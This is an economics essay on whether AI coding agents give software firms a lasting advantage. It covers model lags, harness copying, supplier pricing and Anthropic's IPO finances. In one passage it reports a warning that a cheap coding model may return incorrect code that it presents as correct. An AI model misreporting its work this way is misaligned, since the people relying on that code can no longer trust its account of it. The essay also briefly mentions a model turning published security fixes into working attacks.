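Nicholas Carr, an editor at *Harvard Business Review*, extended the argument to information technology as a whole in *IT Doesn't Matter* (2003). He argued that a resource gives a firm a lasting edge only if it is scarce, and that storing, processing and moving data had become cheap enough for everyone.

His main distinction is between proprietary technologies, such as a patented drug, and infrastructural ones, such as railways and electricity. One company can keep a proprietary technology to itself, but an infrastructural technology is worth far more when everyone shares it. A manufacturer with a private railway, for example, could reach its own suppliers and little else.

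Even so, an infrastructural technology can give some firms an advantage while it is new. Around 1900 the largest American maker of nuts and bolts had its factory near Niagara Falls, the site of one of the first big hydroelectric plants. Most manufacturers at first used electricity to drive the old belts and pulleys that carried power through the factory, but a few gained an advantage by realising that they could put a motor on each machine and scrap the pulleys.

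Carr argues that companies have only a short time to gain an advantage from a new technology. The number of central power stations in the United States grew from 468 in 1889 to 4,364 in 1917, and builders began to put plenty of power outlets in every new factory, so even clever ways of using electricity became standard. He thought software was standardizing office work in the same way. A company that buys a generic application also gets the generic process built into it, and so do its competitors.

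He advised managers to spend less on IT, to let impatient rivals pay for the experiments, and to worry more about breakdowns than about missed opportunities.

The next month's issue of the magazine carried more than a dozen letters in reply (McCredie, 2003, *Does IT Matter to Higher Education?*). CIO's *Why IT Really Does Matter* conceded that Carr's facts might be flawless but called his business assumptions "grotesquely naive". strategy+business' *Does Nick Carr Matter?*, a review of the book that grew out of the article, judged it "flawed — but right".

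The most damaging objection is that not everyone can use the technology well, even though anyone can buy it. In the comments under *IT doesn't matter, part 1*, Carr's repost of his article, the technologist Simon Wardley agreed with most of it but made one exception, which he credited to the management researcher Andrew McAfee. He said that good implementation is an advantage where everybody else is bad at it.

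McAfee and Brynjolfsson later offered evidence for this, reporting that the gaps between firms had widened in industries that used a lot of IT. If computers were just becoming a commodity like electricity, firms in those industries should have grown more alike. But the wider gaps do not prove that IT caused them, or that the same firms stayed ahead.

Data on individual firms support this. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Beyond the productivity paradox*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found in the 1990s that firms with the same investment in IT differed widely in productivity. Firms that combined computers with decentralised ways of working were about 5 percent more productive, while firms that bought computers without reorganising could end up worse off.

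Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim, in *Strength in Numbers*, later studied how far 179 large listed companies based their decisions on data. The firms that relied most on data had output and productivity 5 to 6 percent higher than their other investments and use of IT would predict, so the amount of IT they used does not explain the difference. The researchers also used statistical methods to check whether productive firms were simply more likely to adopt the practice.

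This is the best evidence against Carr, but it concerns one practice at firms that had already adopted it. Competitors can learn to use data too, and a productivity lead of 5 or 6 percent fits his account if it disappears once they do. He allows for such a temporary lead in his history of the electric motor.

### From looms to subscriptions

Coding agents can spread much faster than railways or electric power did. The world's rail network took 30 years to grow from about 17,000 kilometres to 310,000. A software firm doesn't need to build track or a power station, and it can start using a coding agent the day it subscribes. Access alone therefore gives a firm a much shorter head start than a site near Niagara Falls did, and to stay ahead it has to use the agents better than its competitors do.

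The low upfront cost also removes part of Buffett's problem. His mills had to commit millions of dollars to machines that were worth almost nothing once the industry declined. A software firm can cancel a subscription it regrets. But its rivals can subscribe with just as little risk, so prices may come under pressure sooner.

Carr's advice to wait looks worse for the same reason. Waiting made sense when the price of a given amount of processing power fell from $480 in 1978 to $50 in 1985, because buyers who waited avoided a large purchase that would soon be obsolete. A firm that delays a monthly subscription saves only a few months' fees, and in the scheduling market it would lose $500,000 a year once a single rival had the tools.

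The subscription may be the smaller part of the cost, though. *Beyond computation*, by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, suggests that counting intangible assets, such as the new procedures and skills that firms develop around computers, could make computer-related capital at least five times as large as the usual figures. If each dollar of computers in the 1994 study came with four dollars of such investment, the return of 87 cents was about 17 cents on each dollar spent. A competitor who bought only the same computers would have matched just a fifth of the investment. Coding agents may need similar spending on testing, review and training, and a rival cannot get the resulting procedures and skills by subscribing.

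Cochrane's treadmill fits software firms' adoption of new technology better than it fits their prices. Like his farmers, software firms have to keep up with their rivals. But one farmer's maize is much like another's, so buyers can switch freely between farmers. Few business customers can change software that easily. Freshworks adds a yearly increase for inflation when its customers renew, which a farmer selling maize cannot do.

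## How quickly can a firm match a rival's AI coding tools?

A firm can subscribe to its rival's coding agent in an afternoon, but it gets the same saving only if the agent is all the rival has. In the 1990s Jay Barney, who expects AI to give no firm a lasting edge, proposed a way to judge such cases. Something a firm owns or knows how to do gives it a lasting advantage if it passes four tests:

- It is valuable, so it raises revenue or cuts costs.
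- It is rare among competitors.
- It is hard to imitate.
- The firm has an organisation able to exploit it. A patent does little for a company that can neither make nor sell the product.

In 2025, David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Barney applied these ideas to AI in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They found that AI is valuable, but neither unique to any company nor hard to imitate. They left out the test about organisation.

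The three authors argue that a company won't gain a lasting advantage in AI from having more money and chips, cleverer algorithms, better engineers or private data. They say bigger models are very expensive and only slightly better, while small models with 7 billion parameters already do as well as older ones with 70 billion. Researchers publish their algorithms. Engineers change jobs readily, and universities are training more of them. Even private data will matter less as models need less of it. The authors also list business insight as a possible advantage, but don't explain why it wouldn't last.

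In their main example, several startups build AI therapists on the same few models. The startup with the best prompt or the most careful testing may lead at first, but they expect any advantage in the AI itself to "evaporate quickly". A lasting lead would have to come from something else, such as partnerships that bring in patients.

Much of this argument is about companies that build AI models. A software firm that rents a coding agent doesn't need a data centre or a new algorithm, and neither do its rivals, so the conclusion is easier to reach for coding tools than for AI in general.

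Some of the article's supporting claims are weak. It counts semiconductor factories among the technologies that no longer give anyone an advantage, although only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. It also describes GPT-4 as only a few percentage points better than its predecessors on standard tests, but progress since then has been large. On an index of many tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158.

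The authors expect human creativity to stay scarce because AI recombines what it has seen and struggles to go beyond it. That judgement was based on older models and is now out of date. If AI becomes creative too, every firm will be able to rent creativity. That would strengthen the case that AI gives firms little lasting advantage, but it would also mean firms could no longer gain an advantage through creativity, as the authors advise.

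The article's biggest gap is in its claim that "everyone who develops software will have access to those same gains". Everyone has access to the tools, but the gains depend on what a firm does with them, which the test about organisation would have covered. In its account of the article, the University of Utah comes close to conceding this, since it attributes any advantage to how a firm uses AI. The article also gives no indication of how long "quickly" is, and the time differs for models, harnesses and working practices.

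### Models

Most firms can use a new closed model on the day it goes on sale, but some can't. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies were turning to ByteDance's Trae and Alibaba's Qoder in July 2026, after Beijing flagged a security risk in Claude Code. A firm without access to the best closed models can use open-weight models instead, so the time lag between the two is a rough guide to how long it would have to wait to match a rival with access.

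Epoch AI put that distance at an average of four months from January to late May 2026. The difference was 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are imprecise, though. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April, scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but their uncertainty ranges overlap.

Other measurements give both shorter and longer lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for cybersecurity and for a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

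| What the test covers | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 only (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a reported gap of four months would be seven or eight months. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

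Even so, a model seven months behind can do serious work. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

A firm that relies on open-weight models never quite catches up, because the best closed models keep improving. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's 51 points, Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, calculates that Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new leading model every eight weeks, about half the time open models need to catch up. He uses this to explain why the two companies can charge more than their open-weight competitors. This lead matters much less to firms that buy the models, since a competitor with a subscription gets each release at the same time.

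A software firm could gain an edge from a model whose supplier agreed to sell it to no one else, but the edge would probably be short-lived. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months. In Nordhaus's formula, that means a λ of 0.7 to 1.4. With the other numbers from his example, the profit margin falls from 5.8 percent to 0.3–0.5 percent. PitchBook's figure describes competition among model makers, so it is only a rough guide to how long an exclusive deal would stay valuable.

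### The price of catching up

A firm that waits also pays less for what its rival already has. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. For each model they multiplied the tokens it used on a test by the price per token, which gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × (test score) + β₂ × (time),

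after rescaling the scores to allow for the ceiling at 100 percent. The coefficient β₂ shows how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. They concentrated on models that offered the best available combination of score and price.

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The results were similar for science questions, mathematics and software engineering, but the software engineering estimate is much less certain because it rests on only 21 prices for 19 models.

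An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the number of tokens used. Recent models often cost less per token but use many more tokens on each problem, so the price per token exaggerates the saving.

At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, a firm that buys the same capability four months after its rival pays roughly half as much for it, and a firm that waits a year pays between a tenth and a fifth as much. On the science questions, prices fell fastest for the highest scores, by a factor of 31 a year, and slowest for the lowest, by a factor of 1.7. So the newest abilities, which a leading firm would most like to keep to itself, also get cheaper the fastest.

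The cost of running the best models rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because they are bigger and reason for longer. A firm that wants to keep using them therefore faces growing bills, while its imitators get last year's performance for less. A cheaper model with similar performance can appear within weeks. According to the summary in eChai Ventures' *AI agents*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its new GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

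High running costs could still keep small firms from using the best tools. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike (2026) says his startup's agents came to cost $10,000 a week, about what he would expect to pay a good engineer. But suppliers mostly charge for use, so a firm with ten developers needn't spend as much as one with a thousand. It can also choose a cheaper model. In June 2026, Claude Fable cost $10 per million tokens and GLM-5.2 about $1. Pike warns that a cheaper model may lose those savings on a task that is too hard for it, since it can run for a long time and return incorrect code that it presents as correct.

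### Why harnesses are easy to copy

A harness passes the developer's request to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and repeats until the job is done. The developer can watch most of this, because the agent opens files and runs commands in the developer's own project. A desktop harness is also a program on the developer's computer, while the model stays on the supplier's servers. Developers can still learn a good deal about a harness that runs in the cloud from its behaviour. Pike noticed that Cursor, a popular coding tool, sent unfinished work to the code-hosting site GitHub about ten times as often when its agents ran in the cloud as when his team directed the agents themselves. He attributes this partly to standing instructions for the cloud agent to keep going until it strictly needs a person.

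On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally made its coding tool even easier to copy. A routine update to Claude Code included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. The model's parameters did not leak, but Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026) pointed out that competitors could use the leaked code to improve their own products.

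Copies of Claude Code's leaked code appeared on GitHub within hours. According to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, Anthropic sent copyright notices, and GitHub at first reported applying them to a network of 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies of it.

By then developers were already rewriting the program. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used an AI tool to translate it into the programming language Python and published the result as Claw Code, according to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*. Jim L, in *I Tested the Fastest-Growing GitHub Repo Ever*, says the rewrite took less than 48 hours. Claw Code works the same way as the original, but with models from any supplier. It had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub about a week after the leak, though stars indicate interest and are a poor measure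 of how many companies use a program.

Axios notes that outsiders had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, and that the leak mainly showed competitors features that Anthropic had built but not released. Firms can also get a harness for free, because OpenCode, Cline and the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex are open source.

The leak did no obvious harm to Anthropic's sales. Drew reports in *How a Self-Taught Programmer Became the Father of Claude Code* that Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in December to $2.5 billion in February, and then grew faster. About a week after the leak, Anthropic announced that its total annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026), though that was too early to show any lasting effect. Customers who pay for Claude Code are also paying for Anthropic's models, which no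 competitor could copy from the leaked files.

Developers can separate a harness from its model, at least if they are willing to tinker. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes people who run Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, with cheaper models, including OpenAI's. They may lose some quality, since Anthropic tunes Claude Code for its own models. But a software firm that wants a harness as good as its rival's can quickly buy, download or assemble one.

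### The Cursor renewals

A firm that chose the wrong tool may still fall behind if it cannot afford to leave. The best evidence comes from customers of Cursor, which moved most of them to usage-based billing in 2025. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) retells several of their stories from The Information.

One IT consultancy paid Cursor about $200,000 for 800 licences in the year to May 2026. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million to renew at the same usage. The consultancy bargained hard and settled at $250,000. This raised the annual price per licence from $250 to about $313, instead of almost $1,900.

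A supplier can raise its price above a competitor's by roughly what it would cost the customer to switch. If leaving Cursor had meant months of disruption for 800 developers, the company could have insisted on much more than an extra $50,000, so it presumably believed that the consultancy could leave.

Other customers were ready to leave. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva both faced renewal prices about five times higher than the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer said he might not renew because Claude Code offered a better deal. Some firms avoided both suppliers by using open-source harnesses, which Constantin says cut coding bills by as much as 97 percent, though that figure probably includes savings from switching to cheaper models.

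The consultancy expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, after paying it almost nothing in 2025. The $10 million is 40 times the Cursor renewal, which suggests that the consultancy had come to use agents far more, though part of the difference may be price. It had moved its work to another tool easily, but keeping up with other heavy users of agents had become expensive.

Its success at bargaining may be unusual. Tropic, a company that helps businesses buy software, advises customers of Cursor and Anthropic to lock in current prices because they are unlikely to get discounts. Across Tropic's customers, AI pushed renewal prices up by 20 to 37 percent, and negotiating with flexible suppliers brought the typical increase down to about 12 percent. Tropic makes money from such negotiations, so it has some reason to emphasize both the price increases and how much negotiating reduces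 them.

PitchBook's analyst also doubts that switching is easy. Large companies have built Claude Code into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software, and the analyst argues these ties will outlast any lead in benchmarks. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the technology company Mill, expects the opposite. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), he calls the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". Neither gives figures for what switching costs. The renewals are at least real transactions, but they come from a handful of companies and concern Cursor, which may be easier to replace than a tool built into a company's release process.

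The difficulty of switching tools matters for competition between software firms mostly because it could leave a firm stuck with an inferior agent. Nothing in the Cursor stories suggests that a firm would be stuck for years. Even a firm that relies heavily on one tool can try another on a new project and move the rest of its work later.

### Working practices

Rivals need longer to match what a firm learns about using agents. Pike and his co-founder spent a year learning this. Their agents sometimes broke things, so they added tests and guardrails. Then finished work piled up, so they automated the mechanical parts of reviewing it. When checking the look and feel of each change became the next delay, they had the agents attach demonstration videos. By April 2026 the agents were handling routine maintenance safely, and Pike's co-founder was shipping 30 pull requests in a day.

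Controlling the cost was another skill. Among other problems, they found that agents were running tests in a mode that printed every detail, which meant paying for the agents to read all of the output when the word "success" would have been enough. Within a couple of days they had cut the $10,000 weekly bill sharply and kept most of the speed. A rival with the same agents and worse habits could easily pay several times as much for the same work.

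Barney's earlier writing suggests why such practices might be hard to copy. A resource is hard to copy if a firm built it up through a particular history, if nobody quite knows why it works, or if it depends on relationships among many people. A test suite fits the first description because developers add tests over the years as they discover how their product fails. Cloudflare could rebuild Next.js in a week partly because Vercel had published its tests. Private tests give the same kind of help to a firm's own agents, but rivals cannot see them.

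But a rival only needs tests that suit its own product, and agents can help write them. Rivals can also learn what works, since Pike and Intercom's Curran have both published their methods. Pike calls the work "nothing revolutionary" and says it is easiest on a new codebase, which should favour new competitors over established firms with twenty years of old code.

Employees also take know-how with them when they leave. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, almost left Anthropic for good in the summer of 2025, according to Drew. A software firm's best users of agents can move just as easily. Some of what they know is also now stored in ordinary files. Claude Code lets developers package instructions and scripts as reusable "skills", which colleagues can use without working out the method themselves.

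Tool suppliers have a good reason to turn their customers' best habits into features. An unreleased feature in the leaked code would let Claude review its latest session, look for improvements and carry the lessons into later conversations. A firm that had trained its staff to do this by hand would lose its lead when Anthropic released the feature to everyone. Carr described the same process with office software, which had a standard way of working built in.

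Good measurements of skill are scarce. There were wide gaps among Intercom's contributors and among METR's staff, but each set of figures compares colleagues doing different jobs. To learn whether one firm's developers are more skilled than another's, researchers would have to give both groups the same tasks and the same agent.

Without such a study, the best available guide is how long firms took to improve. Intercom took nine months to double its output per head, and Pike's startup took about a year to reach a steady, productive pace. Imitators might be faster because they can skip the experiments that failed, or slower if managers and reviewers resist the change.

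In the scheduling market, a firm that used the tools well earned $1.6 million a year while its less skilled rivals broke even. If the rivals need a year to learn, the firm earns that sum only once. To earn it every year, the firm has to keep finding better methods before its rivals do, and Pike expects each generation of agents to require new ones.

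## Do the companies that sell the tools keep the gains?

Rival software firms can match each other's savings because they buy their AI coding tools from the same few suppliers. If Anthropic or OpenAI could charge nearly as much as its tools save, the software firms would have little left to pass on to their customers.

Fees seem to be well below that level. Suppose a developer costs a firm $15,000 a month and doubles her output with $1,000 of tokens (Intercom's heavier users spend more). Hiring a second developer to do the extra work would have cost another $15,000, so the supplier gets about 7 percent of the value of that work. The supplier will struggle to raise its share if the firm can get an equally good model elsewhere.

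### Interchangeable models or a permanent lead

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*, a leaked memo by Google engineer Luke Sernau. Two months earlier the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model had spread online, and hobbyists were already adapting it for about $100. Sernau expected customers to stop paying for restricted models once free ones were about as good.

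If he was right, models will become a commodity, like maize. Any company with suitable chips can run an open-weight model and sell its output, so no seller can charge much more than the running cost. Companies selling closed models that are no better have to match that price.

The opposing view is that a supplier that keeps releasing better models always has something to sell that nobody else offers, because free open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months or more. Customers move to new models quickly. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models released since April, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis's analysts.

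*Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that open-weight models can limit what other suppliers charge without winning much of the market. A supplier with a better model can charge more for it, but customers can switch to a cheap open-weight model if the premium is too high.

### What buyers on OpenRouter pay

The best public data on this come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to about 400 models from more than 80 providers. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it has just under 1 percent of the market for running language models. Its users can switch models easily, and many of them probably chose it for that reason. A bank with a yearly contract is likely to care less about price than they do, so if sellers of closed models can charge a premium on OpenRouter, they can probably charge one elsewhere.

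Open-weight models have gained a large share of usage. Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed 80 percent of tokens on average, at six times the price of open ones. But by June 2026 the open-weight share had reached 69.1 percent, according to Tunguz. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported that open-weight models processed 56 percent of tokens in August on a similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel.

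The money has moved much less. If closed models process a fraction f of the tokens and cost r times as much, their share of spending is

fr / (fr + 1 − f).

Nagle and Yue's figures put closed models' share of spending at 96 percent. In June 2026, closed models processed 30.9 percent of tokens (f = 0.309). The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, gives a median closed-to-open price ratio of 5.6. At that ratio, closed models would have received about 71 percent of spending. The ratio is uncertain, and its range of 3.75 to 9.05 gives a share between 63 and 80 percent.

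It is unclear from the catalogue whether the premium is growing. The central estimate is a rise of 20 percent a year, but the data are also consistent with a fall of 23 percent or a rise of 86 percent. The analysis counts every model equally, regardless of quality or popularity. The premium looks smaller between models of similar ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on an index of general ability and cost 60 percent as much, so the leader was about 1.7 times as expensive.

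The average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 83 percent between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, as paid usage rose 44-fold and spending rose only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). These figures exclude free models, subscriptions and purchases made directly from AI labs.

Few sellers of closed models cut the price of a model already on sale. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded 732 price changes over 90 days in the autumn, 97 percent of them on open-weight models, which several hosts can compete to sell. Only 6 percent of closed models changed price. Much of the fall in the average price therefore probably came from buyers moving to cheaper models. Selland's *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (2026) found that about 80 percent of tokens went to models costing less than $1 per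 million input tokens, and only 3.3 percent to models costing $5 or more.

In one exception, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80 percent on July 30. Woolf (2026) observes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. At a fifth of its old price, Luna needs five times the usage to bring in the same revenue. Its daily usage rose 13.8-fold during a discount period that summer, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, and OpenAI took most of its new share from other laboratories.

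By autumn, the closed suppliers were also ahead on price. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) compares the strongest models available at each cost per task. An open-weight model was the best buy at 41 percent of budgets in June, but at only 3 percent by the end of October. Village sells software and uses its own score for ability, but the change is large. Sernau was right that free models would push prices down, but he didn't expect the closed laboratories to respond with cheap models good enough to keep their customers.

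Growth in usage may not keep making up for lower token prices. OpenRouter's elasticity measure compares the growth in usage with the fall in price, and a value above 1 means that lower prices increase total spending. The measure was only 1.2 in the fourth quarter, compared with 5.5 two quarters earlier. In the latest four weeks, usage rose by 39 percent but spending barely changed.

### The suppliers' accounts

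Most of Anthropic's revenue, however, comes from customers that spend heavily. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they accounted for 74 percent of revenue, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Established customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

These figures come from Anthropic's filings for its initial public offering, which began with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table gives quarterly figures in billions of dollars. Computing costs for the first two quarters are calculated from published ratios and growth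 rates.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's two main reasons for the return to a loss. Anthropic used $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

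Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is a poor measure of its business, because it includes $94.3 billion of losses that involved no payment to anyone. Investors had lent the company money that converts into shares, and accounting rules required it to record a loss as the shares became more valuable.

Analysts disagree about gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's gross margin on inference, or running finished models, at 85 percent. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses the same figure to answer people who doubt the business. But Anthropic's total computing costs were 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, which left 42 percent.

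Both numbers can be right, because the computing bill also covers training and research, which is why Sacra warns that the bill can't be used to work out a gross margin. If the 85 percent held in the third quarter, serving customers cost at most $2.5 billion, and at least $7.3 billion of computing went on other things. Outsiders can't check that split, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many tokens it processes or what each one costs. Strauss and O'Reilly want the American securities regulator to require disclosure of both figures.

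Revenue also depends on how it is counted. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's sales go through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic counts the full price customers pay there as revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that leaving out the marketplaces' cut would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6 to 10 percent.

OpenAI has lost far more on its operations. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. These results became public through the press.

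The companies that sell coding tools collect a lot of money but pass most of it on. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft. Anthropic spent about $580 on computing for every $1,000 its customers paid it in the third quarter. Cloud companies and chip makers may be keeping more of the gain from coding agents than the companies that sell the tools.

### High margins without profit

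The scheduling firms earned $30 on every customer but made no economic profit, because that money only just covered the cost of developing the product. A company that trains models can be in the same position even with a much higher gross margin.

Suppose a model costs $3.4 billion to train and brings in $4 billion before a better one replaces it. Serving customers costs $600 million, so the gross margin is 85 percent and the remaining $3.4 billion exactly covers the training. If a rival's new model arrives early and halves both revenue and serving costs, the gross margin is still 85 percent, but the supplier loses $1.7 billion.

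Competition can therefore eliminate profit even while the price of a token stays well above the cost of generating it. As long as models earn more than they cost to train, laboratories have a reason to train more, and each new release shortens the time rivals can charge a premium. The supplier with the newest model still earns a premium, as the second view predicts, but spends it on developing the next model.

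A loss in the accounts doesn't prove that this has happened, though. A laboratory might spend $1 billion on a model in one year and earn $2 billion from it in the next, after serving costs. If it also spends $3 billion on a successor in that second year, it reports a loss of $1 billion, even though the first model earned twice what it cost to train and the successor may do the same. The accounts will show whether models are profitable only when spending on training stops growing so fast.

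*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) calculates that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, including training, in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter that fell to $1.72. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the quarter's slower growth partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The best model seems to earn a premium, but that premium can move from one company to another within a few months.

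SemiAnalysis's analysts disagree about what that means for a supplier in second place. Some expect OpenAI to face lower margins and a long price war unless it regains the lead. Others think its sales force, long contracts and customers' habit of using several models will protect it.

A price war could be severe because so many costs are fixed. Anthropic orders most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these obligations with customers who can leave at any time. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that has to pay for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. An airline gains by selling empty seats at almost any price, and a laboratory would gain by doing the same with idle computing capacity. In 2026,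 however, Anthropic was short of capacity and paying extra for more. According to 许, it can also cancel some of its contracts with 90 days' notice.

### The firms in the middle

Many software firms now build AI into their products as well as using it to write code. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* analyzes a theoretical market in which two such firms compete and adapt a single provider's AI to a special purpose, as the legal-software companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters have done with OpenAI's models. The firms supply private data and pay the provider a fee for fine-tuning (further training on that data) and another for each use of the fine-tuned model.

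When computing gets cheaper in this model, the provider and consumers always gain, but the two firms can lose. The paper cites earlier work in which cheaper information technology intensified competition over quality. A simplified example, not taken from the paper, shows how that competition can hurt the firms.

Suppose two firms sell AI legal assistants to 90,000 lawyers. Each has half the market and earns $30 per customer before paying for fine-tuning. To make its product worth s dollars more to every customer, a firm must spend 500s² dollars a year on fine-tuning. A firm whose product is worth a dollar more than its rival's can raise its price by 33 cents and still win customers. Each firm then spends $450,000 to make its product worth $30 more to every customer, and has a profit of $900,000.

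Now computing costs fall, and the provider halves its fine-tuning fee. Each firm can leave quality at $30 and keep the saving, or raise quality to $60. The table shows one firm's yearly profit.

| | Rival stays at $30 | Rival moves to $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays at $30 | $1,125,000 | $375,000 |
| Firm moves to $60 | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |

Each firm does better by moving to $60 whatever its rival does, so both move. Their products are then equally good, so neither firm can raise its price or win customers. Each firm's spending on fine-tuning doubles to $900,000, and its profit halves to $450,000. Customers get a product worth $30 more at the old price, and the provider's sales to the two firms double.

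In the paper's fuller model, the provider chooses both fees, but the results on regulation suggest the same mechanism. Policies that increase competition over quality always reduce the two firms' profits and raise the provider's, while those that increase competition over price can do the reverse.

The paper assumes a single provider, which is its main weakness as a guide to 2026. A firm that dislikes OpenAI's fees can fine-tune an open-weight model and pay any of several hosts to run it. That limits how much a provider can charge, but it doesn't stop the race between the two firms. Coding agents could start a similar race over features. If both firms can build twice as many, both may have to, and customers would get more for the same price.

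### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A supplier can also compete with its customers by selling directly to their users. Cursor built its coding product largely on models from other companies, including Anthropic. When Cursor later raised its renewal prices, it lost customers to Anthropic's Claude Code. Investors have sold shares in other software firms after Anthropic launched products that might compete with them.

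The supplier starts with a cost advantage. At a gross margin of 85 percent, a job that Anthropic sells for $100 costs it $15 to run. A firm that resells the job has to charge more than $100 to make a profit, while Anthropic could charge $50 for it in its own product and still cover its running costs.

Undercutting a reseller can reduce Anthropic's profit, however. If the reseller would have bought from Anthropic anyway, Anthropic gives up $85 of gross profit on that sale to earn $35 by selling directly to the user. Such a low price benefits Anthropic only if the reseller was likely to use another company's model, or if a direct relationship with the user is worth something later. Undercutting also gives every other customer a reason to find a second supplier, which makes Salesforce's work on a harness that can switch between models look sensible.

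Anthropic faces the same risk from Google, which sells it computing power, distributes its models and competes with it through Gemini. Anthropic's commitments to Google's cloud had reached about $121 billion by November 2026, according to Rijo.

### Models the laboratories keep for themselves

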